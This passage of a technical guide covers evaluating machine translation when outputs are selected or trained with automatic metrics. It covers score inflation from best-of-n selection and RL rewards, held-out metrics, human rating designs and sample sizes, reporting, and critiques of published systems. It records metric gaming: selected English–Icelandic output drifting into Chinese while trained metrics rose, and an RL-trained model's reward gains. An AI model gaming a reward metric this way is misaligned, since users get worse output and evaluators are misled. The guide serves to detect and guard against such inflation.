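where A is a single rater's score. Suppose each metric correlates at 0.5 with one rater, the raters correlate at 0.5 with each other, and the metrics correlate at 0.75. The real share is 0.25/(0.5 × 0.75), or 67%. Without the correction it would appear to be 33%.

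The estimate is rough. The share would be 74% if the true value of R were 0.45, and 61% if it were 0.55. The estimate also relies on the normal model, so it describes ordinary candidates and moderately sized pools. A set of 400 random candidates will probably contain none of the rare absurd outputs that are selected from a pool of 1,000.

### When an overlap metric falls

A fall in chrF or BLEU after selection does not prove that the translations got worse, because good paraphrases can also score lower on these metrics. *REBEAL* compared two professional German translations of the same English texts, using only sentences where annotators had found no errors in either version. The average chrF score was just 59.9. Since two correct translations can score this low against each other, a fall of a few points may reflect only a change of wording.

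Tan and colleagues' human ratings show that relying only on overlap metrics can rank two systems in the wrong order. For English–Japanese, people scored the 3-billion-parameter model's best of 1,024 candidates more than 17 points above a single sample from the 7-billion-parameter model. BLEU and chrF++ never ranked a smaller model above a larger one, however many candidates the smaller model had.

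An overlap metric's errors can correlate negatively with those of the selection score. The overlap metric gives lower scores to free phrasing, which the trained metric scores highly, so the real share in the formula can exceed 100%, meaning that the overlap metric understates the gain.

Small changes mean little in either direction. Lavie and colleagues estimated how much two systems' scores must differ for an 80% chance that people will also see a statistically significant difference. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold was 2.8 points for chrF, 3.0 for BLEU and 1.7 for COMET-22. The COMET threshold is probably too low for a system that used COMET to select its outputs.

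### Reading the pattern

No combination of automatic scores settles the question, but some are much more informative than others.

| After selection | What it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained metrics, LLM judge and overlap metrics all rise | Quality very probably improved | How much, and whether there are faults that every metric misses |
| Trained metrics rise, overlap metrics fall | The wording has moved away from the reference | Whether the new wording is a good paraphrase or an error |
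| Trained metrics rise, an unrelated LLM judge does not | Much of the gain is probably inflation | Whether the judge is sensitive enough to see a small improvement |
| Only the selection score rises | Most of the gain is probably inflation | Whether there is a real gain too small for the other metrics to detect |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Overlap scores fell in both the 2022 test of MBR with BLEURT and the 2024 test of MBR with MetricX, but human raters found an improvement only in the 2022 test.

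Training can produce a more extreme version of the same pattern. Tan and colleagues compared their reranked output with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning with a larger CometKiwi as the reward:

| English–Chinese, 7 billion parameters | xCOMET | MetricX | ReMedy | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 73.62 | −3.10 | 64.59 | 35.2 | 29.7 |
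| Best of 1,024 | 79.12 | −2.31 | 67.01 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| Trained on CometKiwi | 78.01 | −2.43 | 66.36 | 27.8 | 24.0 |

The last two systems score similarly on the trained metrics, but the trained model scores 7.6 points lower on BLEU. Reranking reaches similar trained-metric scores without losing overlap with the reference. The trained model's loss of overlap doesn't prove that its translations are worse, but it deserves a human check.

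### How independent were the metrics in the reranking study?

To guard against metric interference, Tan and colleagues used CometKiwi-22 only for selection and reported six other metrics: BLEU, chrF++, COMET-22, xCOMET, MetricX and ReMedy. All six use references, which CometKiwi does not. They supplemented these metrics with human ratings for English–Japanese.

The six held-out metrics provide only two kinds of evidence, trained metrics and word overlap. COMET-22 is the weakest check because it shares its training data with the selector. xCOMET comes from the same developers, and MetricX also learned from human scores collected at WMT. BLEU and chrF++ measure nearly the same thing. The study did not include a prompted LLM judge, which would have been a third kind of evidence.

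The English–Icelandic results confirm this, since every trained metric rose as the output drifted into Chinese and only the overlap metrics fell. In English–Japanese, selection did help, as the trained metrics indicated. Without the overlap scores and the human ratings, a reader could not have told the two cases apart. A greedy baseline and human ratings at pool sizes between 1 and 1,024 would have strengthened the study.

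A later paper by one of the same researchers, *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025), describes Kaze-MT, a Japanese–Chinese entry to WMT25. The system sampled 512 candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the best average rank on CometKiwi-22, MetricX-24 and ReMedy. AutoRank included none of these exact models, but it included other versions of CometKiwi and MetricX. Kaze-MT came 4th of 41 on AutoRank and between 8th and 13th in the human evaluation.

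| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | Human-rated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaze-MT | 0.569 | 0.605 | −4.8 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.549 | 0.582 | −5.1 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude 4 | 0.545 | 0.556 | −5.6 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 5.9 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.546 | 0.558 | −5.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 10.0 |

All three trained metrics ranked Kaze-MT first. Both judges ranked it below GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 and slightly above Mistral Medium, as people did. xCOMET was not used in the selection, but it was as misleading as the two metrics whose relatives were used. Tan and Monz acknowledge that related metrics may explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings.

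### Splitting the metrics into two halves

A team that doesn't want to drop any metric from its composite can split the metrics into two halves, select outputs with the first half and report the second, then select again with the second half and report the first. Each metric then has one result from a run that didn't use it for selection. Both runs can use the same candidate pools, so the only extra work is some scoring.

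Selecting with fewer metrics does reduce quality a little. Take six metrics in the normal model with pools of 20, where quality and each metric's error have a standard deviation of 1:

| Correlation between errors | Quality gain, selecting with all six | Quality gain, selecting with three | Rise in the selecting half | Rise in the reporting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 1.62 |
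| 0.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 2.27 |

Selecting outputs with one half of the composite and reporting results with the other loses between 2% and 6% of the quality gain. The check is least effective where this loss is smallest. When errors correlate at 0.6, it removes only 18% of the inflation, because the reporting half shares most of the selecting half's mistakes.

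How much inflation the reporting half removes therefore depends on how the team divides the metrics. Suppose the six consist of two families of three, with errors that correlate at 0.6 within a family and 0.3 between families. If each half is one family, the reporting half removes 59% of the inflation. If each half has two metrics from one family and one from the other, the reporting half removes only 28%. Mixing the families gives slightly better selection, with a quality gain of 1.48 instead of 1.42, but keeping them together is better for checking a result.

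The team can still deploy the full composite after the test. The held-out gains then describe two slightly weaker selectors.

### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the selection metric instead of replacing it. Their method, MintAdjust, learns what score the metric would normally give to a translation that looks the same to other metrics. It needs no human ratings:

1. Choose the metric to correct, here COMET, and several others as inputs. The main experiment used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
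2. Collect translations that no metric selected, such as greedy output.
3. Score them with all the metrics, and train a random forest to predict COMET from the other four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000 trees of at most four levels.
4. Score the translations from every system in the comparison with the four input metrics, and let the forest predict their COMET scores.
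5. Rank the systems by the predicted scores instead of the real ones.

Suppose a selected translation scores 90 on COMET, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually score 87. MintAdjust replaces the 90 with 87. It treats the 3-point difference as inflation, although some of it may reflect real quality that only COMET measures.

Pombal and colleagues tested the method on the WMT24 results for Tower, which used COMET for MBR decoding. Each score is soft pairwise accuracy over comparisons between Tower and another system, averaged across 11 language pairs. The strongest systems were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

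| Score used for ranking | All systems | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Over all systems, the correction made no practical difference. On the strongest systems it raised accuracy by 0.007, and about three-fifths of that came from Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.218 to 0.266. That is still poor, since a metric that gave even odds in every comparison would score at least 0.5. The correction changed nothing in six of the 11 language pairs.

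Replacing COMET with another trained metric would have been slightly worse than keeping it. The results by language suggest that this is because the trained metrics gave the forest little disagreement to learn from. Against the strongest systems, COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX had the same accuracy to four decimal places in eight of the 11 language pairs, so they very probably ranked Tower the same way with the same confidence. chrF differed from them, and was much more accurate in Japanese–Chinese (0.788) but almost always wrong in English–Czech (0.019). A metric that gave Tower lower scores in every pair would produce this result, because it would be right only where Tower was overrated.

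Some other versions of MintAdjust did better. The best used only reference-based metrics as inputs, learned from the translations of all the other systems, and reached 0.8656 over all systems. But it was the best of 18 versions scored on the same test data, so choosing it by that score probably inflated its lead somewhat.

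## Checking the gain with human judges

Metrics that miss the same kinds of errors can all show a gain when the translations have not improved, so a team should have people read some of the translations before publishing a gain. Readers' time is expensive, and how much a team learns from a given number of hours depends largely on how it designs the comparison.

### MQM, ESA and contrastive ESA

Annotators do the most work under MQM. In the version by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a professional translator reads each segment in the context of the whole document and highlights every error. Each error gets a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Fixed weights then turn the marks into a score:

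| Mark | Error points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

A translation with one mistranslated clause, two awkward phrases and the wrong style of quotation mark scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1. Annotators mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 to 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced keeping the rankings stable and separating the systems.

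ESA leaves out the error categories. The annotator highlights each error and labels it minor or major, then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues expect this score to be more reliable than one given without marking errors first, because the annotator has just looked at them.

Contrastive ESA shows the annotator several translations of the same document side by side. The annotator highlights the errors in each one, using a special tag for missing text, and scores each translation in steps of 5 points. Written descriptions define the scale. A score of 85 or more means little or no proofreading is needed, 45 to 60 means the translation is usable only after substantial revision, and 20 or less means the text needs to be translated again. Text in the wrong language gets 0. Annotators can go back and change earlier scores. An average gain of 2 points is equivalent to two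 in five segments moving up one step.

*Contrastive ESA* tested the method with professional translators, who rated ten English–Japanese translations of each document. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per translated segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. Adding a fourth translation brought no further benefit. Annotators also marked fewer errors with three translations (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9), so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly. The gap between the best and worst systems also narrowed, from 22.4 to 18.7 points, so a gain measured side by side is not comparable with one from separate scoring.

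Contrastive ESA usually gives the most useful results for the effort when checking a selection step. Its three columns can hold the greedy output, a random candidate and the selected candidate, the same three that the team scored with its held-out metric. MQM is worth the extra work when the team needs to know which kinds of error changed. Its categories let Kovacs and colleagues see that accuracy was getting worse while fluency improved. Ordinary ESA is still useful when the texts are too long to compare on one screen, or when the team is adding one system to a set that annotators have already scored separately.

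### Setting up the comparison

Annotators should rate the selected output and the greedy output for the same source segments. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) estimated that using different segments for the two systems raised the variance of the measured difference by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, a team would need 2.8 times as many segments for the same precision.

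As in the test by Kovacs and colleagues, the same person should rate both versions of a segment, preferably on the same screen. When *Contrastive ESA* showed annotators two translations at a time, scores given on the same screen differed by 14.7 points on average, while scores given on different screens differed by 18.9. The extra difference is probably noise, since they saw all the translations of a document either way.

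Raters should not know which version is which. Freitag and colleagues removed the systems' names and gave each rater a different random order, and a team should likewise shuffle the columns for every document. Even with shuffling, a translation scores about 0.5 points lower when a stronger one is next to it. This small bias hardly matters between systems 10 points apart, but it is a quarter of a 2-point gain. It should be smaller when the two outputs are nearly equal in quality.

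The main sample should be random. For WMT25, the organisers had people rate the half of the test data on which the systems' translations differed most. This ranks systems efficiently but tends to exaggerate the average difference between two outputs. If a randomly sampled segment has identical greedy and selected outputs, the team can record a difference of zero without paying anyone to rate it.

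A second, smaller sample should contain the segments on which the selection score and the held-out metrics disagree most. The team can standardise each metric's change from greedy to selected output and take, say, the 50 segments where the selection score rose most relative to the held-out metric. Mistakes that the selection score rates too highly are likely to be concentrated there. The team should report these results separately from those for the random sample, because segments chosen for disagreement can't be used to estimate the average gain.

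The statistical test should be paired, meaning it uses the difference between the two scores for each segment. WMT uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size. This can mislead when selection causes rare but serious failures. Suppose the selected output is 2 points better on 95 segments and 50 points worse on five. The average change is −0.6 points, but the Wilcoxon test shows a highly significant improvement because each 50-point loss counts only by its rank. A paired t-test or a permutation test on the average difference avoids this problem.

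### Sample size and cost

The number of segments depends on how much the paired differences vary and how small a gain the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of δ points at the 5% significance level, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. A value of 20 points is realistic for unrelated systems. The average difference of 14.7 points on the same screen corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 if the differences are normally distributed. Two outputs from the same model may differ less, so a pilot with 50 segments is a good way to estimate σ.

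With σ at 20, and one annotation of each output at 90 seconds, the cost rises steeply as the gain gets smaller:

| Gain to detect (points) | Segments | Annotation time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 6 |
| 3 | 349 | 17 |
| 2 | 785 | 39 |
| 1 | 3,140 | 157 |

The formula assumes that segments are independent. Paragraphs from the same document share a topic and style, so it is better to sample a few paragraphs from each of many documents than many paragraphs from a few documents.

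A common design has two annotators rate 400 segments for each of two systems, which takes 40 hours at 90 seconds per annotation. The same 40 hours would cover 800 segments with one annotation per system, which is normally the better choice for detecting a gain. Suppose the paired differences have a variance of 400, half of it from rater noise. Averaging two raters reduces the variance to 300, and 400 segments then give a 64% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. With 800 segments rated once, the chance is 81%. The team still needs some double annotation to measure agreement, but 100 segments may be enough for that.

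Ninety seconds per segment is near the top of the range at WMT25, where the average went from 23 seconds for English–Ukrainian to 101 for English–Italian. Rating the outputs side by side would cut the 40 hours to about 28 if it saved as much time as in *Contrastive ESA*. Adding the random candidate as a third column would bring the total to about 41 hours, roughly as long as rating two outputs separately.

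A team with many variants can also collect more human ratings for the stronger ones. *Pearmut* (2026) describes the annotation tool that WMT26 used. The tool can have people rate every system on a few segments, then sample systems in proportion to 1/rank. With three systems, each draw has a 55% chance of picking the leader and an 18% chance of picking the last system. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) simulated such methods on past WMT ratings, starting with five segments for every system, and found that the best methods came close to an ideal allocation. But picking a variant by its human scores inflates those scores too, so the team should measure the winner's gain over greedy output on segments that weren't used to pick it.

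### What human ratings can miss

Annotators often disagree. Kocmi and colleagues had all the annotators for a language pair rate the same segments, then correlated their scores. The correlation was 0.17 for English–Maasai, 0.23 for English–Chinese, 0.57 for English–Serbian and 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. Neither the time annotators took nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

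These agreement figures depend on the translations as well as the raters. Agreement in Egyptian Arabic was high largely because the wrong dialect was easy to spot. In English–Chinese, most systems scored between 75 and 88, so raters had only small differences to judge. Comparing greedy and selected output from one model will usually resemble the Chinese case, so a team should expect low agreement and plan for a larger sample.

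More ratings average out random disagreement but not a shared bias. An expert who re-examined the Serbian ratings found that annotators had missed non-existent words and marked correct passages as errors. Some had also marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and the scores they gave ranged from 10 to 90. When the expert re-rated 40 documents, two systems looked overrated in the official results and one looked underrated. Written instructions would have helped with the alphabet problem. A team should also read a sample of its annotators' marks before relying on the average.

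Raters may also reward fluency at the expense of accuracy, as trained metrics can. The comparison by Freitag and colleagues suggests that the choice of rater matters. On a scale from 0 to 6, crowd workers gave one Chinese–English system 5.11, above two human translations at 5.09 and 5.03. Professional translators on the same scale gave the system 3.98 and the human translations 4.34 and 4.29. Under MQM, the system had 1.91 more error points than the better human translation, and four-fifths of that gap came from accuracy errors. The crowd workers evidently missed many errors of meaning, though the study does not prove that fluent wording misled them. The best protection is to have bilingual professionals mark errors against the source.

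If selection improves style without removing errors, the gain may not appear in ratings based on marking errors. WMT25 annotators gave literary texts the highest scores of any domain, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation can score high by being free of errors even if it loses the author's voice.

Finally, a real gain may be too small to detect. With 400 segments and a standard deviation of 20, a measured gain of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 3. This result is not statistically significant, but it does not show that selection failed. The team should still publish the interval. If the selection score rose by 5 points, the interval rules out a real gain that large.

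### Combining a few ratings with many metric scores

A team can score thousands of segments with a metric but can pay for human ratings of only a few hundred. Prediction-powered evaluation combines the metric scores and human ratings without carrying over the metric's bias. It is based on prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Gao and colleagues adapted for comparing translation systems.

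For each segment, let h be the human score of the selected output minus that of the greedy output, and let m be the same difference on the metric. People rate a random sample of L segments, and U segments have only metric scores. The estimated gain is

gain = (mean of h, rated) + λ × (mean of m, unrated − mean of m, rated)

Suppose human judges find an average gain of 1.6 points on the rated segments. The metric's average gain is 4.6 points on those segments and 5.0 on the unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 1.6 + 0.5 × (5.0 − 4.6) = 1.8 points. The metric affects the estimate only through the 0.4-point difference between the two groups, which suggests that the rated sample happened to contain segments where selection helped slightly less. If the metric overrates every selected output by 3 points, that error raises both of its means equally and cancels out.

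The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The value that makes it most precise is

λ = Cov(h, m) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(m)]

When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between h and m. At r = 0.5, the team needs a quarter fewer ratings, so it can detect a 2-point gain with about 590 rated segments instead of 785. At r = 0.3, it needs only 9% fewer. The selection score may have a low r because much of its difference between selected and greedy output is error. A held-out metric will probably save more ratings.

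Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data from 2022 to 2024. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones, and compared the estimates with the result from human ratings of the full set. When they used only the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding the human ratings raised this to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. MetricX narrowed them much more than BLEU did.

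The standard test can overstate significance when the rated sample is small, because the team has to estimate λ and the variances from few segments. In simulations, Gao and colleagues found a permutation test more reliable for small samples, though less likely to detect a real difference. They compared competing WMT systems, not selected and greedy outputs of one model, so the reduction in human ratings could be smaller for a selection check.

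#### Why old ratings will not do

The method works because the rated and unrated segments come from the same comparison, so the metric has the same average bias in both groups. A team can't substitute existing ratings of its older systems, even thousands of them, because those ratings measure the metric's bias on unselected outputs.

Suppose two older systems differed by 3 points on the metric but by 2.5 in human ratings, a bias of 0.5. In a new comparison, selection raises the metric by 5 points, of which only 2 are real. Subtracting the old bias leaves a gain of 4.5 points, which is still 2.5 too high. Human ratings of the selected outputs would have shown the full bias of 3 points.

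Ratings of output selected from 20 candidates are also a poor guide to output selected from 100, because inflation grows with the number of candidates. The team also cannot use the segments it picked for disagreement between metrics in the formula, because they are not a random sample.

### When a language model can stand in for people

Sometimes a team cannot find raters. Even the WMT26 organisers could not get human ratings for English–Korean, according to WMT (2026). An LLM judge is the obvious substitute, and recent results are encouraging for comparisons between systems. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues tested open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The models' system-level correlations with human judgements were higher than those of older trained metrics and higher than the agreement between human annotators.

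However, individual annotators are noisy, so agreement between them is a modest standard. An LLM judge can exceed it and still share a bias with the selection score. An LLM judge is also a poor choice for identifying which translations selection made worse, given the weak segment-level results that Lavie and colleagues reported.

The 30% coverage that Gao and colleagues found for GEMBA points to a more basic problem, which is that a judge's confidence interval is centred on the judge's own scores. Scoring thousands of segments makes the interval very narrow but does not move it closer to the human result.

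An LLM judge can reasonably replace people for screening variants during development, where a wrong decision does little harm, and for confirming a large difference between systems in a language for which researchers have validated it. It can also supply m in prediction-powered evaluation, which corrects the judge's bias. It cannot replace people when a related judge selected the outputs, as in the entry that *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes. It is also not enough for measuring a gain of 1 or 2 points, or for checking a requirement it may miss, such as the use of Egyptian Arabic.

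A team can also use a human study to test the automatic judge, by running the judge on the same greedy and selected outputs that people rated and comparing the two average gains on a common scale. If the judge shows a gain of 4 points and the human ratings show a gain of 2, the judge overstates the gain by about 2 points, within the sampling error of the human study. This estimate applies only to the selection score, pool size and language pair tested, so the team should repeat the human study when any of them changes.

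## Writing up a result, and judging someone else's

Readers can account for selection only if they know which scores a team used to select outputs and which it used only to measure them. The team usually has this information already, so reporting it takes little effort.

### What to report

A write-up should give the formula of the selection score, because even a familiar name can refer to different scores. The J of the 2025 detoxification task multiplied scores from three neural models, and *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) identifies the exact release of each. *AMEND* (2026), which describes another detoxification system, also reports a J, but the two are not comparable because the three factors in *AMEND* are a check against a list of toxic words, word overlap with a human rewrite, and a rule-based test of punctuation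 and spacing.

The team should also state the weights and the data it used to set them. Lonkar recommends treating a composite as a secondary summary beside all its components, and testing whether other plausible weights change the result. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run an online shop, reports such a test in one small table. The top four models and the last keep their places under all three sets of weights, but shifting 0.2 of the weight from business results to reliability moves GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers can repeat this test for any weighted mean if they have the average of each component. A sentence-level product like J can't be recomputed from those averages, so a team that uses one should release its scores for every output.

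Metric versions matter as much as the formula. Zouhar and colleagues searched 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that cite COMET and found that at least 12% reported COMET scores without the model that produced them. Numerical precision can also change the scores. Running COMET on a CPU with 8-bit numbers raised one set of English–Chinese scores from 0.842 to 0.881, while the metric's accuracy at ranking pairs of systems fell from 0.933 to 0.608. Half precision on a GPU left the scores unchanged.

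To make these details easy to report, the same researchers released sacreCOMET, a program that prints a signature such as `Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`. The signature lists the versions of Python and the COMET package, the numerical precision, and the model. For an LLM judge, the equivalent details are the dated model name, the full prompt, and the sampling settings.

The remaining items are the pool size, the greedy baseline, the held-out scores, and the human results with intervals. Automatic scores need intervals too. In the detoxification task, GemDetox placed first in the nine-language group with a J of 0.6852, and the runner-up scored 0.6850. Even if the two systems' scores on a sentence typically differed by only 0.1, the standard error over the 5,400 test sentences would be 0.0014, seven times the lead. *AMEND* shows how to calculate an interval from 100 sentences by resampling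 the differences between two systems 5,000 times, though such an interval does not account for bias in the metric.

*Shared Context Candidate Scoring with Jointly Adapted Readout Networks* (Du, Fu and Shen, 2026) is a good example of labelling, although its system picks answers from a list instead of writing text. Du, Fu and Shen used a weighted composite on development data to choose among five saved versions of a model, and the chosen version scored 74.93%. Their main result is a separate figure, 74.32% on public benchmarks, and they warn readers not to confuse the two. They also disclose that these benchmarks had influenced earlier design choices, so they were not a fresh test.

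### One result, written two ways

Suppose the team in the opening example has now checked its English–German system with an unrelated LLM judge and with professional translators. It could announce the result like this:

> The new system improves English–German translation from 80 to 85 on a score that combines two leading metrics. An LLM judge (74 to 76) and professional translators (72 to 74) confirm the improvement.

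Or it could write:

> Professional translators scored the new system's output 2.0 points higher than greedy output from the same model (74.0 against 72.0 on the ESA scale of 0 to 100; 95% interval 0.6 to 3.4; 800 random segments). An LLM judge that had no part in training or selection also scored it 2 points higher (76 against 74). The system samples 20 translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest selection score, which is the equal-weight mean of CometKiwi-22 and MetricX-24 in QE mode, both rescaled to 0–100. The developers set the weights on an older test set. The selection score rose from 80 to 85 (CometKiwi from 79 to 83, MetricX from 81 to 87), but this does not measure the gain in quality, because the system selects by that score. The appendix lists the metric versions and the judge's prompt.

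The second version leads with the human result because that is the best evidence of quality. Readers can now see which number the claim is based on, but they can't treat the difference between 5 and 2 as the amount of inflation, because the selection score and the ESA ratings use different scales. The second version drops the word "confirm" because the judge and the translators support the existence of an improvement but not the figure of 5. It also replaces "joint score" with "selection score" so that readers know the system maximised this number.

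The first version leaves out what scored 80. Naming the greedy baseline makes clear that the comparison isn't with a random candidate, which would have made the gain 7 points. The interval shows that the real gain could be as small as 0.6 points. The component scores show that neither metric fell while the other rose, and the source of the weights shows that they weren't tuned on the test set.

The pool size lets readers judge how much selection alone could raise the score. With 20 candidates, a standard deviation of about 3.7 points within each pool is enough for the selected candidate to score 7 points higher than a random one, even if all the candidates are equally good.

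### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should begin by finding out which scores to set aside, then weigh the evidence that remains.

1. Did the system choose its outputs with a score that the paper reports, or with a close relative of one? If so, a gain on that score is not evidence of the size of the improvement. If the paper doesn't explain how the system chose its outputs, the reviewer should ask.
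2. Did a metric influence the model's training? Filtered training data, ranked pairs and rewards all count, including any used for a base model that the team downloaded. If so, the reviewer should look for a comparison with the model before tuning, on unrelated metrics.
3. Are any of the remaining metrics independent? A judge from the system's own model family is not, and neither is a relative of the selecting metric. If every metric has such a connection, the automatic scores cannot show how much quality improved.
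4. Did the baseline have the same advantages? If one system keeps the best of 20 outputs and its rival produces only one, selection may explain the lead. If both select from equal pools with the same score, the difference between them is more informative, though both scores are inflated.
5. How many variants did the team score on the test set? If it kept the best of several, it should repeat the comparison on unused data. A warning sign is a table of settings in which the best entry is also the headline result.
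6. Do the components and held-out metrics agree? If one of them fell, the paper should report the loss alongside the gain.
7. Did people rate the outputs, and is there an interval? An interval entirely above zero supports an improvement. One that includes zero leaves the question open. Without human ratings, the paper should limit its claim to the metrics.

### TranslateGemma

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, built on the general-purpose Gemma 3 models. The report clearly answers the first two questions. Google used the QE mode of MetricX to help choose the source sentences for the training data, then to pick translations from 128 samples per source. It was also one of five rewards in reinforcement learning, along with chrF, an error-marking model built from Gemma 3, a naturalness judge based on the model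 being trained, and a general reward model.

The automatic results are MetricX and COMET-22 scores, averaged over 55 language pairs. Professional translators also rated three of the models under MQM in ten pairs:

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET-22 | Human-rated error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |
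| TranslateGemma 27B | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |

The MetricX gains probably include some inflation. Google accurately describes COMET-22 as a metric that the training did not explicitly optimise, but COMET-22 may share errors with MetricX. The automatic results include no unrelated metric.

Both metrics rank the 12B model above the larger Gemma 3 27B, and Google highlights this as a gain in efficiency. The translators rated the 12B model worse in seven of the ten language pairs, better in two and equal in one. In English–Serbian, it had 15.8 error points and the 27B model had 10.4. The metric scores and the human ratings come from different texts, and the metric scores cover many more languages, so inflation may not explain the whole disagreement. But the human ratings do not support the claim that the smaller model surpasses the larger one.

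The evidence for the 27B model is stronger. It had 0.7 to 1.7 fewer error points than Gemma 3 27B in seven pairs and was only 0.1 worse in the two pairs into German. It was clearly worse in Japanese–English (13.4 against 11.6), which Google traced to mistranslated names, a known weak spot of trained metrics. The same person rated every system's version of a document, but the report gives no intervals. The 27B model is probably better than its base model in most of the tested pairs, by an uncertain amount. Nobody rated the 4B model or the smaller Gemma 3 models, so only metrics support the claimed gains over base models of the same size at 4B and 12B.

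A test on text in images shows why question 6 is useful. The 12B model's MetricX error improved from 2.33 to 2.08, but its COMET-22 score fell from 74.9 to 72.8.

### A detoxifier that outscored human rewrites

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning to rewrite toxic sentences. The reward for each rewrite was

λ × probability of being non-toxic + similarity to the input

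The paper reports a J of 69.61 for the system and 65.36 for human rewrites. It concludes that the system outperforms human annotators, although nobody rated the outputs by hand.

The reward and J both measure toxicity and similarity, but with different models, which gives some protection against inflated scores. Increasing λ from 5 to 7 did not improve the style score. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward's classifier may miss toxicity that J's classifier detects. The reward did not include fluency, which was lower than when they fine-tuned the same base model on all the human-written pairs (88.38 against 93.14).

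The fifth question exposes a larger problem. The researchers varied three settings: λ, a data-filtering threshold, and the share of human-written pairs used before reinforcement learning. The chosen configuration had the highest J in all three tables, and its score of 69.61 matches the main results, so the tables very probably use the test set. The paper describes a validation set for the fine-tuning stage but does not say what data determined λ. Seven of the eight other configurations scored below 67.83, the J of the older system ParaDetox. The new system's lead over ParaDetox may therefore come partly from choosing a configuration that happened to do well on this test set.

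Results on two other datasets are more convincing because they do not appear in those tables. The system's J was 51.34 on one, against 44.47 for the conventionally fine-tuned model, and 72.65 on the other, against 68.73. This supports the claim that the training method raises J on new kinds of text.

The claim about human annotators has much weaker support. J gives light edits higher scores because it compares each rewrite with the toxic input. Its classifiers also reject some of the human rewrites.

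### What a small team can claim

A small team that can't run a dozen metrics or pay translators to rate 800 segments can still label the selection score, state the pool size, score the greedy output, and calculate chrF, which needs no special hardware.

Some human checking is also feasible. For *CausalDetox* (2026), a study of how to make language models less toxic, two of the authors rated the outputs of three systems for 60 prompts. They saw the outputs in random order, without knowing which system had produced each one, and reported how often they agreed. At a minute per output, this would take each of them three hours. Authors are not ideal raters, even when they do not know the source. Also, 60 prompts would reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more on a 100-point scale, if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 20 points.

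Reading outputs can reveal failures, though it cannot measure a gain. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* reports a manual review of 150 outputs per language, in which roughly 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless.

A claim about quality needs at least a greedy baseline, one unrelated held-out metric, and blind ratings of both outputs for about 100 random segments. One bilingual person can do the ratings in five hours, at 90 seconds each. With a sample this size, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the measured gain, which is enough to establish a large gain or rule out a large loss. Prediction-powered evaluation can narrow this interval by using metric scores for the remaining segments. Gao and colleagues show that even a metric whose scores correlate negatively with human ratings can help.

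If the team in the opening example had less evidence, it would have to make a weaker claim:

| Evidence | What the team can claim |
|---|---|
| 800 rated segments | "Selection improves translations by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4)." |
| 100 rated segments and an unrelated judge | "Raters saw a gain of 2.0 points (95% interval −1.9 to 5.9), and an unrelated judge also scored the output higher. A loss of more than 2 points is unlikely." |
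| An unrelated judge only | "An unrelated judge scored the output 2 points higher, which suggests an improvement. Nobody has rated the translations." |
| The selection score only | "Selection raises the selection score from 80 to 85. Its effect on quality is unknown." |
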